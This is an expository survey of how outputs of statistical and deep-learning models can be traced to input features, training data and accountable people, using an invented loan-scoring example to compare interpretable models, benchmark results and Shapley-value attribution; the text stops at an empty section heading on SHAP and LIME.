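# Tracing a Model's Output to Its Features and Training Data, in Statistical and Deep-Learning Models

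## What it means to trace an output, and what accountability asks

A predictive model takes in information about a case and returns an output, such as a credit score, a diagnosis or the next word of a sentence. Lenders, hospitals, employers and public offices use these outputs, and when an output goes against someone, that person, a regulator or a court may ask why. Tracing an output means linking it back to what produced it, which might be the facts of the case, the past examples used to fit the model, the calculations in between, or the people who decided to build the model and use it this way. Statisticians, computer scientists and scholars of public administration have each worked on part of this problem, but they often use the same words for different things, so this section defines the terms first.

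### Models, parameters and training

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define a model as a fixed function that turns an input into a prediction, given a set of numbers called parameters. This definition covers both Newton's law of gravity and a chatbot. Training, also called fitting, sets the parameters using past data. The input consists of input features, each one item of information about the case, such as an income or a word in a text. The three physicists argue that, on this definition, a machine-learned model differs from a classical one only in size. That is right mathematically, but size matters a great deal for tracing an output.

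Statistical models are at the small end, with few parameters and a form that a person chose. In *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, Bradley Efron (2020) fitted a logistic regression (a formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability) to records of 812 very sick newborns at an African facility, 207 of whom died. The model had a constant and one weight for each of eleven input features, including gestational age, body weight and the Apgar score, a quick rating of a newborn's condition. Gestational age had a weight of −0.47, so a longer pregnancy lowered the estimated risk of death. Efron could put a margin of error on each weight and test whether it differed from zero; six of the eleven did.

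A linear regression model is appealing because every feature has one weight, with a sign and a size. But *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when input features are strongly correlated, the weights can change greatly from one dataset to the next, and near-identical features can have large weights of opposite sign, even while the predictions stay good.

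A neural network starts from the same operation and repeats it. Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Each unit in the next layer does the same to the first layer's results, and so on to the output. Efron calls networks "elaborate logistic regression programs", which is a fair description of any single unit. The network differs from logistic regression in its middle layers, where training, rather than a person, determines what the sums measure. The patterns that the network comes to represent there are its internal features.

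A deep-learning model has many such layers and up to billions of parameters. Even the network that Efron trained on gene readings from 102 men had 780,736 parameters. The parameters of a classical regression have an explicit statistical or physical meaning, as *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) puts it, while those of a deep network have no clear statistical interpretation. Gambhir and colleagues compare the situation to a pseudo-random number generator, whose next number anyone with the code could predict in principle but nobody can in practice.

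Boosted decision trees fall between the two. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no splits on named inputs. In Efron's newborn data, the top split put babies below 0.6654 on a measure of airway blockage into the group with the better outlook. Boosting adds up many small trees, choosing each new one to best improve the fit of the sum so far. Efron ran 400 such steps on the prostate data, and the resulting model misclassified two of the 51 men he had kept for testing. The neural network misclassified seven or eight, so the most opaque model was not the most accurate on this small dataset. A person can read any one of the trees, but reading 400 together is much harder. The splits also create new predictors that no analyst listed in advance, though each still refers to a threshold on a named input. Gambhir and colleagues rank tree ensembles as "somewhat interpretable", and add that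 any such ranking is subjective.

### A refused loan

An invented lender will serve as the running example. Its analysts chose three input features, and past loans supplied the numbers in the formula:

score = 1 + 0.5 × income − 4 × debt ratio − 0.6 × missed payments

Income is in thousands of euros a month, the debt ratio is debt divided by income, and missed payments is the number missed. The lender approves applications that score 0 or above. The model is a logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability of repayment using the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), so a score of 0 means a 50% chance of repayment.

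| | Income | Debt ratio | Missed payments | Score | Chance of repaying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.7 | about 33% | refusal |
| The average applicant | 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | about 82% | approval |

The applicant's sum is 1 + 1.5 − 2 − 1.2 = −0.7. If the lender replaced the formula with boosted trees or a deep network, the applicant would still want the same explanation, but the lender would find it much harder to give.

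### Four questions in one

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) argue in *Null importance* that the question "Which features drove this output?" has no single answer. They make the point by asking when a feature does *not* matter. A feature might be irrelevant because the model's output never changes with it, because it carries no information about the outcome (either alone or once the other features are known), because leaving it out does not reduce accuracy, or because changing it in the world would not change the outcome. These tests agree in simple settings but often disagree when features are correlated or redundant.

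Efron's prostate data show how much two of them can differ. He trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and it used 348 of 6,033 genes. He then deleted all 348 and trained again. The new forest had an entirely different set of "important" genes and made no errors on the test men. The first forest used its 348 genes, but they weren't necessary for accurate prediction.

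For the refused applicant, it helps to separate four questions, which partly overlap with the distinctions that Raskutti and colleagues draw.

The question of what the model did with the inputs concerns only its function. Each missed payment lowered the score by 0.6. The applicant's postcode had no effect because it is not in the formula, even if repayment closely tracks postcode in the lender's region.

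The question of what change would have altered the output is still about the model, but the answer also depends on the cut-off. With one missed payment instead of two, the score would have been −0.1 and the lender would still have refused. With none, the score would have been 0.5 and the lender would have approved.

A model can predict an outcome in the world, such as whether a borrower repays, from things that do not cause it. In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Joshua Kroll (2018) notes that a model might well learn that the quality of a borrower's clothing correlates with income and hence with creditworthiness, even though wearing nice clothes does not make anyone creditworthy. He thinks validators should reject such a model.

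Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, turn the causal question into a quantity. For a feature X and an outcome Y, they take the average of Y if someone set X one standard deviation above its mean, and subtract the average of Y if someone set X one standard deviation below:

E[Y | do(X = +1)] − E[Y | do(X = −1)]

The "do" marks an intervention, as opposed to merely observing cases where X happens to be high. They then built small artificial systems with known causes and compared this effect with SHAP, a popular method for scoring how much each feature contributes to a model's prediction. A feature that was a result of the outcome scored high on SHAP but had no causal effect. An early cause that worked entirely through another feature scored low, although manipulating it would have changed the outcome considerably. In lending, for example, the number of letters from a debt collector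 would predict default very well, but cancelling the letters would not help anyone repay. Losing a job might affect default only through income, in which case job loss would add little to the predictions of a model that already includes income.

People confuse the model with the world often enough for this to be a practical problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists claims from published applied papers that treat a feature's score as a causal effect, including that one feature is more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon". No standard method supports such a claim without strong extra assumptions about how the data arose. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that explanation methods by default explain "the model, not the world", and that presenting their results as anything else resembles pseudo-science. It is right about the default, but the comparison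 to pseudo-science seems too harsh on careful users, who can add a causal model of their own.

The model learned the weight of −0.6 from earlier borrowers. If more of those with missed payments had repaid, the weight would be closer to zero and this applicant might have got the loan. Neither the formula nor a list of changes the applicant could make would show this. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats the training data as one of three places to which an analyst can trace an output, along with the input features and the model's internal components. The methods have much in common, since an analyst can blank out an input, remove a training example and retrain, or disturb part of the network, and then see how the output changes. Tracing components matters most for deep networks, where it substitutes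 for reading the formula, which nobody can do.

### Who has to answer, and to whom

An answer to any of the four questions describes a model, its data or the world. Accountability also involves people, who have to answer for what they do. The usual definition in this field comes from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration writing about the European Union. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

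In the loan example, the actor is the lender. Its conduct includes choosing the three features, the past loans to learn from and the cut-off at 0, and deciding to let the score settle this case. Bovens insists that the actor could face consequences, because this possibility separates being called to account from handing out information. He also denies that transparency is enough. A lender could publish its whole formula on its website without any particular body having the task of examining it.

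Other definitions are narrower. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) discusses Bovens's definition alongside that of the political scientist Staffan Lindberg. For Lindberg, accountability includes the right to punish an actor for failing to give an account, which he separates from punishing the actor for what it did. Under his definition, a lender that gave a full, honest account of a terrible rule would have met its obligation. Bovens's definition suits lending better, since an honest account does little for someone harmed by a bad rule.

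A forum can judge conduct only if it can connect that conduct to a result. Traceability provides that connection. In *Outlining Traceability*, Kroll (2021) argues that someone must be able to establish how a system worked mechanically, how people created it, and for what purpose, so that the records of its construction and operation bear on the goals of whoever governs it.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses a scenario to show why the mechanics of tracing alone are not enough. A bank's chatbot answers mortgage questions. A customer follows its guidance, and the underwriters later find the recommended product unsuitable. The bank's reviewers need to know which version of the model was live that day, which instructions and settings were active, who approved the release and whether anyone had pushed through an emergency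 fix. Scoring the words in the customer's question would not supply any of these facts. According to the paper, many organisations have them scattered across configuration files and email threads.

*From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) points out that some technical standards define traceability so broadly that each element of a product should establish its reason for existing, but that the traced record can't establish whether the reason is good. For example, a log may show that a manager approved the cut-off on a certain date, but the forum has to judge whether the manager should have approved it.

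The actor may also be hard to identify. An outside firm may have built the lender's software, and a credit bureau may have supplied the count of missed payments. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and notes that courts and regulators often avoid it by holding the whole organisation to account. Kroll's 2018 paper supports this approach from the technical side, arguing that people chose to use the system and judged it fit for the purpose, so they should be the ones to receive complaints that nobody can understand it.

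Bovens has a matching problem of many eyes, since different forums want different information and judge by different standards. Four of them matter here:

- The applicant wants to know whether the facts were right and how to get the refusal reversed. Contestability is the ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it undone. Few applicants can impose consequences by themselves, so by Bovens's definition they usually need another body behind them.
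- An internal validator, an employee who checks models before and during use, wants to know whether the weights are stable and whether the model does its intended job. A validator with a veto can stop a release.
- A regulator looks across thousands of decisions for patterns that no single refusal would reveal.
- A court tests the lender's conduct against detailed legal standards, which is why Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind. What the law lets each of the others demand varies from place to place.

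Researchers and practitioners disagree about what a good answer to these bodies looks like, and they hold six broad views. Some think the lender should use an interpretable model, whose formula or rules a person can follow from input to output. Advocates of feature attribution would allow a model of any complexity and divide its output among the input features, giving each a score. Others favour counterfactual explanations, which state what change to the input would have changed the output, without describing the model's inner workings. Advocates of training-data attribution would score each training example by its effect on the output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to follow the computation inside the network through the features it has learned. Others, including Kroll, put records and tests ahead of explanations of single outputs, because an organisation must answer for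 how it built, checked and used the model.

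## The view that a model should be readable as it stands

The best-known case for interpretable models is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, writes about decisions such as bail, medical treatment and credit, where a mistake can seriously harm someone. She wants organisations to use models that people can follow directly for these decisions, instead of a black box with a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. She defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that a company keeps secret.

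### The explanation should be the model

Rudin's main argument is about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. She treats an explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, the organisation could use it instead of the black box, so it must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong about one person in ten, and someone looking at a particular refusal cannot tell whether the explanation is wrong in that case.

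An imitation can also match the original model's outputs while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history both correlate with race in the data, so a score that used only those two could produce the same pattern. She prefers to call such results "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

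This argument works well against imitations of a model, but less well against partial statements about it, which can leave things out without being false. "The postcode played no part in this refusal" can be exactly true of a deep network that nobody can read from end to end, and a lender could test it by changing the postcode and running the network again. Rudin's separate complaint that many explanations leave out too much to be useful is a better objection to partial statements.

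Rudin's practical arguments don't depend on any of this. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to account for it themselves, and she suspects that many don't know this. A readable formula would make the omission obvious. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130), and a defendant who can't see how the entries affect the score will struggle to show that an error changed it. With the invented lender's three-feature formula, an applicant could see that the lender had counted two missed payments instead of one, and work out how much the mistake changed the result.

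### Reading the loan formula

The lender's formula was score = 1 + 0.5 × income − 4 × debt ratio − 0.6 × missed payments. To explain the refusal, an analyst can take the difference between the applicant and the average applicant on each feature and multiply it by that feature's weight.

| | Applicant | Average applicant | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
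| Debt ratio | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −4 | −0.8 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Total | | | | | −2.2 |

The average applicant scores 1.5, and adding the contributions, which total −2.2, gives this applicant's score of −0.7 exactly. This arithmetic is the model's own, so the explanation must be faithful. Weights in different units can't be compared directly. The debt ratio has by far the largest weight but not the largest contribution, because its weight is the effect of raising the ratio by a whole unit, as in going from no debt to debt equal to income.

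In a logistic regression, the score is the logarithm of the odds of repayment. Adding to the score therefore multiplies the odds, and one more missed payment multiplies them by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. This factor is the same for every applicant, but the effect on the probability varies. For the refused applicant, a third missed payment would lower the chance of repayment from 33% to 21%. For someone with a score of 4, one more missed payment would lower the chance from 98% to 97%.

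To turn contributions into the reasons in a refusal letter, the lender can keep a stock phrase for each feature, rank the contributions from the most negative upwards, and print the phrases at the top of the list. Here the letter would give the number of missed payments first, then debt that is high relative to income, then income. (How many reasons a lender must give, and how specific they must be, is a matter for the law.)

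The ranking depends on the comparison, though. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with an ideal customer who has an income of 6, no debt and no missed payments. The contributions become −1.5 for income, −2.0 for the debt ratio and −1.2 for missed payments. Debt now comes first in the letter and missed payments last. Both letters follow correctly from the same formula. Even with a readable model, someone has to choose the reference customer and be able to defend the choice.

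### Curves, points and short rules

A plain regression assumes that every step counts the same, so a fifth missed payment is as bad as the first. A generalised additive model drops this assumption. It still adds up contributions, but each comes from a curve instead of a fixed weight. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) writes the general form as

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃, x₄) + …

where each x is an input feature and each f is a curve learned from the data. The third term takes two features together, which lets the model treat, say, high debt differently at different incomes. In the loan example, the curve for missed payments might take off 1.0 for the first, another 0.3 for the second and almost nothing after that. The reader looks up the applicant's position on each curve and adds the heights. Contributions and reasons then work exactly as before.

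The explainable boosting machine is a widely used model of this kind, available in the free software package that *InterpretML* (2019) introduced. It learns each feature's contribution by boosting, as *Compositional Function Networks* (2025) explains. Unlike the trees in an ordinary boosted model, each of its trees may use only one feature or one of a few chosen pairs. All the trees that use only income add up to a single curve for income, so thousands of trees reduce to a handful of charts.

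A scorecard, which is simpler still, assigns a small whole number of points to each of a few facts, and the user adds them up. Doctors have used scorecards for decades, and Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, cite a well-known score for the risk of death in intensive care. Rudin shows a five-item card that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. Three items on prior arrests add a point each, release between the ages of 18 and 24 adds a point, and release at 40 or over subtracts one. A total of 0 corresponds to a risk of 26.9%, 1 to 50% and 4 to 95.3%.

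A computer chose those points. The choice is hard because a card with ten features has almost 17 trillion possible versions if each weight can be any whole number from −10 to 10. Rudin says that fitting a logistic regression and rounding its weights, the obvious shortcut, tends to give inaccurate cards. Her group's software searches for the best card directly and takes a few minutes when the number of features is moderate.

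Rule lists and short decision trees use a few yes-or-no questions instead of a sum. Rudin compares COMPAS with a list of three rules that an algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Broward data, its true and false positive rates were similar to those of COMPAS. Anyone can also see that the list uses sex and age, and object to that. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the comparison is weaker evidence about machine learning and doesn't show that three rules would match the best boosted trees. Rudin does cite other studies in which readable and standard methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

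The usual method of growing a decision tree picks the best split at each step and never revisits earlier splits. Newer methods search for the best tree as a whole. According to Vidal and Ferry, several studies found that this raised accuracy on new cases by a few percentage points. Vidal and Ferry add that a single tree of either kind is rarely competitive on complex tasks.

### What a coefficient does not say

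Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, retells a case that advocates of readable models often cite. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues were building a model to help a hospital decide which pneumonia patients to admit. It predicted deaths well, but it gave patients with asthma a *lower* risk of dying because doctors had treated them more aggressively, and so more of them survived. A hospital that used the model to send low-risk patients home would have put these patients in danger. Because the model was readable and editable, the researchers could find the asthma term and remove it.

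The case supports Rudin, but it also shows how easily a reader could misinterpret a readable model. The asthma term correctly described both the model and the records, and was wrong only as a claim about how asthma affects people with pneumonia. The researchers noticed the problem because asthma is well known to be bad for the lungs, and they would probably have missed a more plausible number.

Even the plain meaning of a coefficient is narrower than it looks, because it assumes the other inputs stay fixed. The income weight of 0.5 is the difference in score between two applicants whose incomes differ by €1,000 and who have the same debt ratio and missed payments. A pay rise, however, also changes the debt ratio. The applicant earns 3 with a debt ratio of 0.5, so the debt is 1.5. If income rises to 4 and the debt stays the same, the ratio falls to 0.375, which adds 0.5 to the score on top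 of the 0.5 from income. The score rises from −0.7 to 0.3, and the lender approves. Someone who looked only at the income weight would have expected a score of −0.2 and a second refusal.

That example concerns only the model's own arithmetic. In reality, low income may itself lead people to miss payments, and the income weight leaves out that part of income's effect because the formula holds missed payments fixed. The weight on missed payments may also pick up the effects of illness or divorce, which the lender never recorded. Epidemiologists use the term "Table 2 fallacy" for reading every coefficient in a model as the causal effect of its feature, because medical papers often list the coefficients in their second table. A researcher may have chosen the features so that *one* coefficient estimates a causal effect, but the others usually don't, and estimating each of those effects may require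 a different set of other features in the model.

A feature can get a large weight even when it has no relation to the outcome. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Suppose a different lender wants to predict how much borrowers will repay, and each will repay exactly what they have in savings. The lender can't see savings, only the bank balance on the day of application, which also includes any wages that have just arrived. All figures are in thousands of euros.

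| Borrower | Savings (unseen) | Wages just paid in | Balance | Amount repaid | Best prediction from balance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Recent wages reveal nothing about repayment by themselves. The borrowers without them repay 2 on average, and so do the borrowers with them. But the balance alone can't separate B from C, and wages can. A regression with both features finds a perfect formula:

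amount repaid = balance − wages just paid in

Wages get a weight of −1, equal in size to the weight on the balance, because subtracting them cancels out noise in the balance. A lender using this formula to write a letter might tell borrower B that recent wages counted against the application. That would be true of the formula, but B would reasonably, and wrongly, conclude that the lender considers being paid a bad sign. Stefan Haufe and colleagues made the same point about brain imaging in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A sensor can get a large weight even if it records none of the brain activity under study, because it picks up interference that the model needs to subtract from another sensor.

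A readable model is still faithful, since the formula does subtract wages. But people may be more tempted to confuse a model with the world when they can read it, because each number looks like a finding. Strongly correlated features make this worse because their weights are unstable.

Models also become harder to read as they grow. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two, and Sankaran notes that linear models become unwieldy when many coefficients differ from zero. With 300 terms, a reader could still check any one of them, and a computer could still rank the contributions for a refusal letter. But the reader could no longer see how the terms work together, and so could not notice that something is missing or that two terms count the same thing twice. Rudin says that COMPAS, with its 130 or more factors, would count as interpretable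 if its owner published it, which seems generous given the limit of about seven items that she cites.

### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must predict less accurately than a black box, though many people who accept the arguments above still prefer black boxes because they expect better predictions. When the data consist of meaningful columns, she writes, complex and simple methods often perform about the same once analysts have prepared the data well. Her example from lending is a 2018 contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Her group won one of the prizes with an additive model, and she reports no difference in performance between the readable and opaque entries.

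Opaque models have improved since then. For years the leading models for tabular data were boosted trees, such as XGBoost and CatBoost. Recently, tabular foundation models have outperformed them on many benchmarks. The best known is TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on huge numbers of artificial tables. A lender can give it a table of past loans and a new application, and it returns a prediction in one pass, without any fitting. The lender never gets a formula fitted to its own loans, because those loans are part of the input to every prediction.

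*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test. It compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. The main measure was the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Two further experiments on the larger datasets cut the data to small samples, such as 750 loans, and made defaults artificially rare. The study also checked whether predicted default rates were right on average across all 14 datasets.

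| | AUC, all 14 datasets | AUC with 750 loans | AUC when 0.25% default | Average predicted default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.673 | 0.689 | 0.08 points too low |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | 0.677 | 0.683 | 1.27 points too high |
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | 0.700 | 0.718 | 1.42 points too low |

Logistic regression does rank borrowers less accurately than CatBoost or TabPFN-3. Given 100 pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, it would put about 71 or 72 in the right order, compared with 75 for CatBoost and about 76 for TabPFN-3. But with only 750 loans, the boosted trees had almost no advantage over it, and with very rare defaults they did slightly worse. Logistic regression also got the overall default rate nearly right, while TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in all 14 datasets. Baesens and colleagues consider this underprediction a minor problem for approving loans and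 a serious one for managing a bank's total risk, although a later correction can often fix it.

A gap of three to five pairs in 100 matters for a lender's profits and for applicants, since a worse ranking means refusing more people who would have repaid. But readable models can do better than plain logistic regression, and the 33 methods did not include a generalised additive model. The logistic regression was also not always readable. When a dataset had more than 99 usable columns (one had 2,986 to begin with), the researchers first compressed them into at most 99 blends of the originals, and a weight on a blend of hundreds of columns explains very little.

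Other results suggest that the right readable model can close much of the gap. *XNNTab* (2025) reports macro F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, for several models on seven datasets. Logistic regression came within 0.04 of XGBoost on three of them, but on another it scored 0.358 against XGBoost's 0.974. A single decision tree scored 0.932 on that dataset, so most of the loss came from fitting a linear model to nonlinear data, and very little from using a readable model. The paper's own model, a neural network whose internal features its designers translate into rules, scored 0.955 there. Whether that network counts as readable depends on how much one trusts the rules to represent its features.

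For additive models, *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) finds explainable boosting machines competitive with XGBoost and random forests on standard datasets. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, cite an earlier comparison of additive models as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off. Their own study ran 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting a quantity, explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for short equations performed best fairly consistently. For sorting cases into two classes, as in lending, no method was reliably best, and a dataset's properties gave little help in choosing one. An organisation that wants a readable classifier should therefore expect to try several methods. Those that optimise most heavily for small models also took much longer to train.

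Additive models can represent a few pairs of features that act together, but they lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many features in combination. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes this weakness but finds the models competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

General leaderboards show a wider gap, partly because of how they keep score. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) checked 1,053 datasets by hand and kept only 51 as realistic tests. They rank models by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten times out of eleven. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2026 TabPFN-3 was rated 1,626 and at least eleven of the 99 entries were rated higher. On those ratings,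 TabPFN-3 should beat the default forest about 97% of the time. But Elo ignores the size of each win, so a model that was always slightly better would get the same rating as one that was always far better. The margin can be modest. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 over 49 datasets and XGBoost averaged 0.828. Erickson and colleagues also found that individual models usually did best when the researchers averaged many differently tuned versions, which makes the winners even harder for a person to read.

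Rudin objects to benchmarks in general because they hold the data fixed. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Much larger gains came from reading a model, noticing that something looked wrong, and repairing the data or the assumptions behind it. This is plausible, and the asthma case fits it, but it is one team's account of its own project. There was no rival team that worked just as hard on the data using black boxes and post-hoc explanations.

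The two approaches can also be combined. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes an earlier system called GAMformer, a foundation model that takes a table as input and outputs the curves of an additive model. Nobody can follow how the network arrived at the curves, but a lender could inspect them, edit them and use them without the network. Scorecards are similar, since few of their users could follow the search that chose the points.

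On present evidence, a lender with a table of ordinary financial facts would probably lose a little accuracy by choosing a good additive model, and might lose none. It can't know which without trying one. Rudin proposes a rule that would make it try, by requiring anyone who introduces a black box for a high-stakes decision to report how accurate the readable alternatives were. Her stronger proposal would forbid a black box wherever a readable model performs equally well. The reporting rule seems more workable, because "equally well" is hard to settle when models differ by a pair or two in 100. It would also let a regulator or court question the size of the gap and the lender's reasons for thinking it justifies the loss of readability.

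### Why images and language differ

All of these comparisons use tables, where someone has already decided that quantities such as income, debt and missed payments are worth recording, and each column means the same thing in every row. Images and text don't come with such columns. In a photograph, the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing. If a bird moves slightly to the left, nearly every pixel value around it changes, though it is still the same bird. A curve for pixel number 4,017 would be readable but useless, and Rudin agrees that it makes no sense to seek readability by keeping only a few pixels.

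A word carries more meaning than a pixel, but its meaning still depends on the words around it. An additive model of film reviews would probably give "not" and "bad" a negative weight each, and so score "not bad" as negative. Adding a term for that pair would fix the problem, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 1.25 billion pairs, and many sentences depend on combinations of more than two words. A deep network instead learns internal features that respond to combinations of inputs, such as an edge, a beak or a phrase like "not bad". Baesens and colleagues describe deep learning as the uncontested leader for images and language. A lender that started to score free-text applications would face the same choice between a readable model and a deep network.

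For images, Rudin still aims for readability, though she accepts that it needs a different definition. Her group builds networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a sparrow, the network finds that its head resembles the head of a known clay-coloured sparrow, its throat resembles another's, and so on, and then adds up the similarities. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from. The final sum is as easy to read as a scorecard, and it is the network's real calculation. But the deep layers compute each similarity, so a person can see that the network matched two heads but can't read why they scored as similar.

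## The view that the output should be divided among the inputs

A bank that scores loans with boosted trees or a deep network has no formula to read, but it still has to write refusal letters. Advocates of feature attribution want to give the bank a table with one number per input feature, where the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and some reference output. The invented lender could get such a table directly from its three-feature formula.

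One attraction of this view is that the same method can work on any model. Vidal and Ferry note that a post-hoc method may need only black-box access, which is the ability to submit cases and see the outputs. A regulator could therefore score the inputs to a model whose code the vendor keeps secret. The other attraction is that the scores can follow from axioms, which are rules that a fair division must satisfy. An analyst states the axioms and then proves that only one way of dividing the output satisfies them.

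Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start close to Rudin: the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. For complex models they accept a stand-in, which is always a sum:

explanation = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Here φ₀ is the reference output, each z is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and each φ is that feature's score. Rudin objects that an imitation of a model must be wrong somewhere. This imitation matches the model's output exactly for the applicant in question, but only in total, and the whole difficulty is deciding how to divide that total among the features.

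Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) also reply directly to Rudin in *Explainable AI for Trees*. They simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the relationship more curved, a linear model began to put weight on irrelevant features, so its readable weights became misleading. They conclude that boosted trees with good attributions can be easier to interpret than a linear model. This is a fair criticism of linear models, but an additive model with curved terms might have worked just as well, and they did not compare one.

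### Averaging over every order

The best-known rule for dividing the output comes from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who asked in 1953 how players who earn something together should share it. In attribution, the players are the features. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. The amount a feature changes v when it is added can depend on which features are already present. Shapley's solution is to add the features one at a time in every possible order, record the change each one makes, and average each feature's changes over all the orders.

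Suppose a lender's rule refuses an applicant only when the debt ratio and the number of missed payments are both high. Count a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0.

| Order | Debt ratio adds | Missed payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio first | 0 | 1 |
| Missed payments first | 1 | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

For n features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

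The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the change when i joins S.

Shapley's value satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the whole change in output.
- Symmetry: two features that always make the same difference get the same score.
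- Dummy: a feature that never makes a difference gets 0.
- Linearity: if one game is the sum of two others, so are its scores.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* sketches the proof. Any v is a sum of simple games, each of which is worth a fixed amount if every member of some group is present and 0 otherwise. In each game, features outside the group get 0 by the dummy axiom, and members get equal shares by symmetry and efficiency. By linearity, a feature's Shapley value for v is the sum of its shares in these games. The Shapley value therefore splits every joint effect equally among the features that take part in it.

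The refusal rule is a simple game with a group of two. An applicant who had a high debt ratio for years and then missed some payments might say that the missed payments caused the refusal. The Shapley value ignores this history by design, because it averages over both orders in which the two inputs can be added.

The features in the invented lender's formula don't interact, so the order makes no difference. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that each feature of a linear model gets its weight times its value's distance from the average. These are the same contributions as in the previous section.

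That holds for the score, but *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) points out that a logistic model has three outputs someone might want to explain: the log-odds (the lender's score), the probability and the decision. They divide as follows when measured from the average applicant.

| Output explained | Income | Debt ratio | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −2.2 |
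| Chance of repaying, in percentage points | −11 | −18 | −20 | −49 |
| Decision (approval 1, refusal 0) | 0 | −½ | −½ | −1 |

The lender would still approve the average applicant with either this applicant's debt ratio or missed payments, but would refuse with both. Changing income makes no difference to the decision, whatever order the inputs are changed in. The score and the decision can both be divided exactly among the inputs, but only a letter based on the score could give income as a third reason.

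### SHAP, LIME and the cost of exact answers

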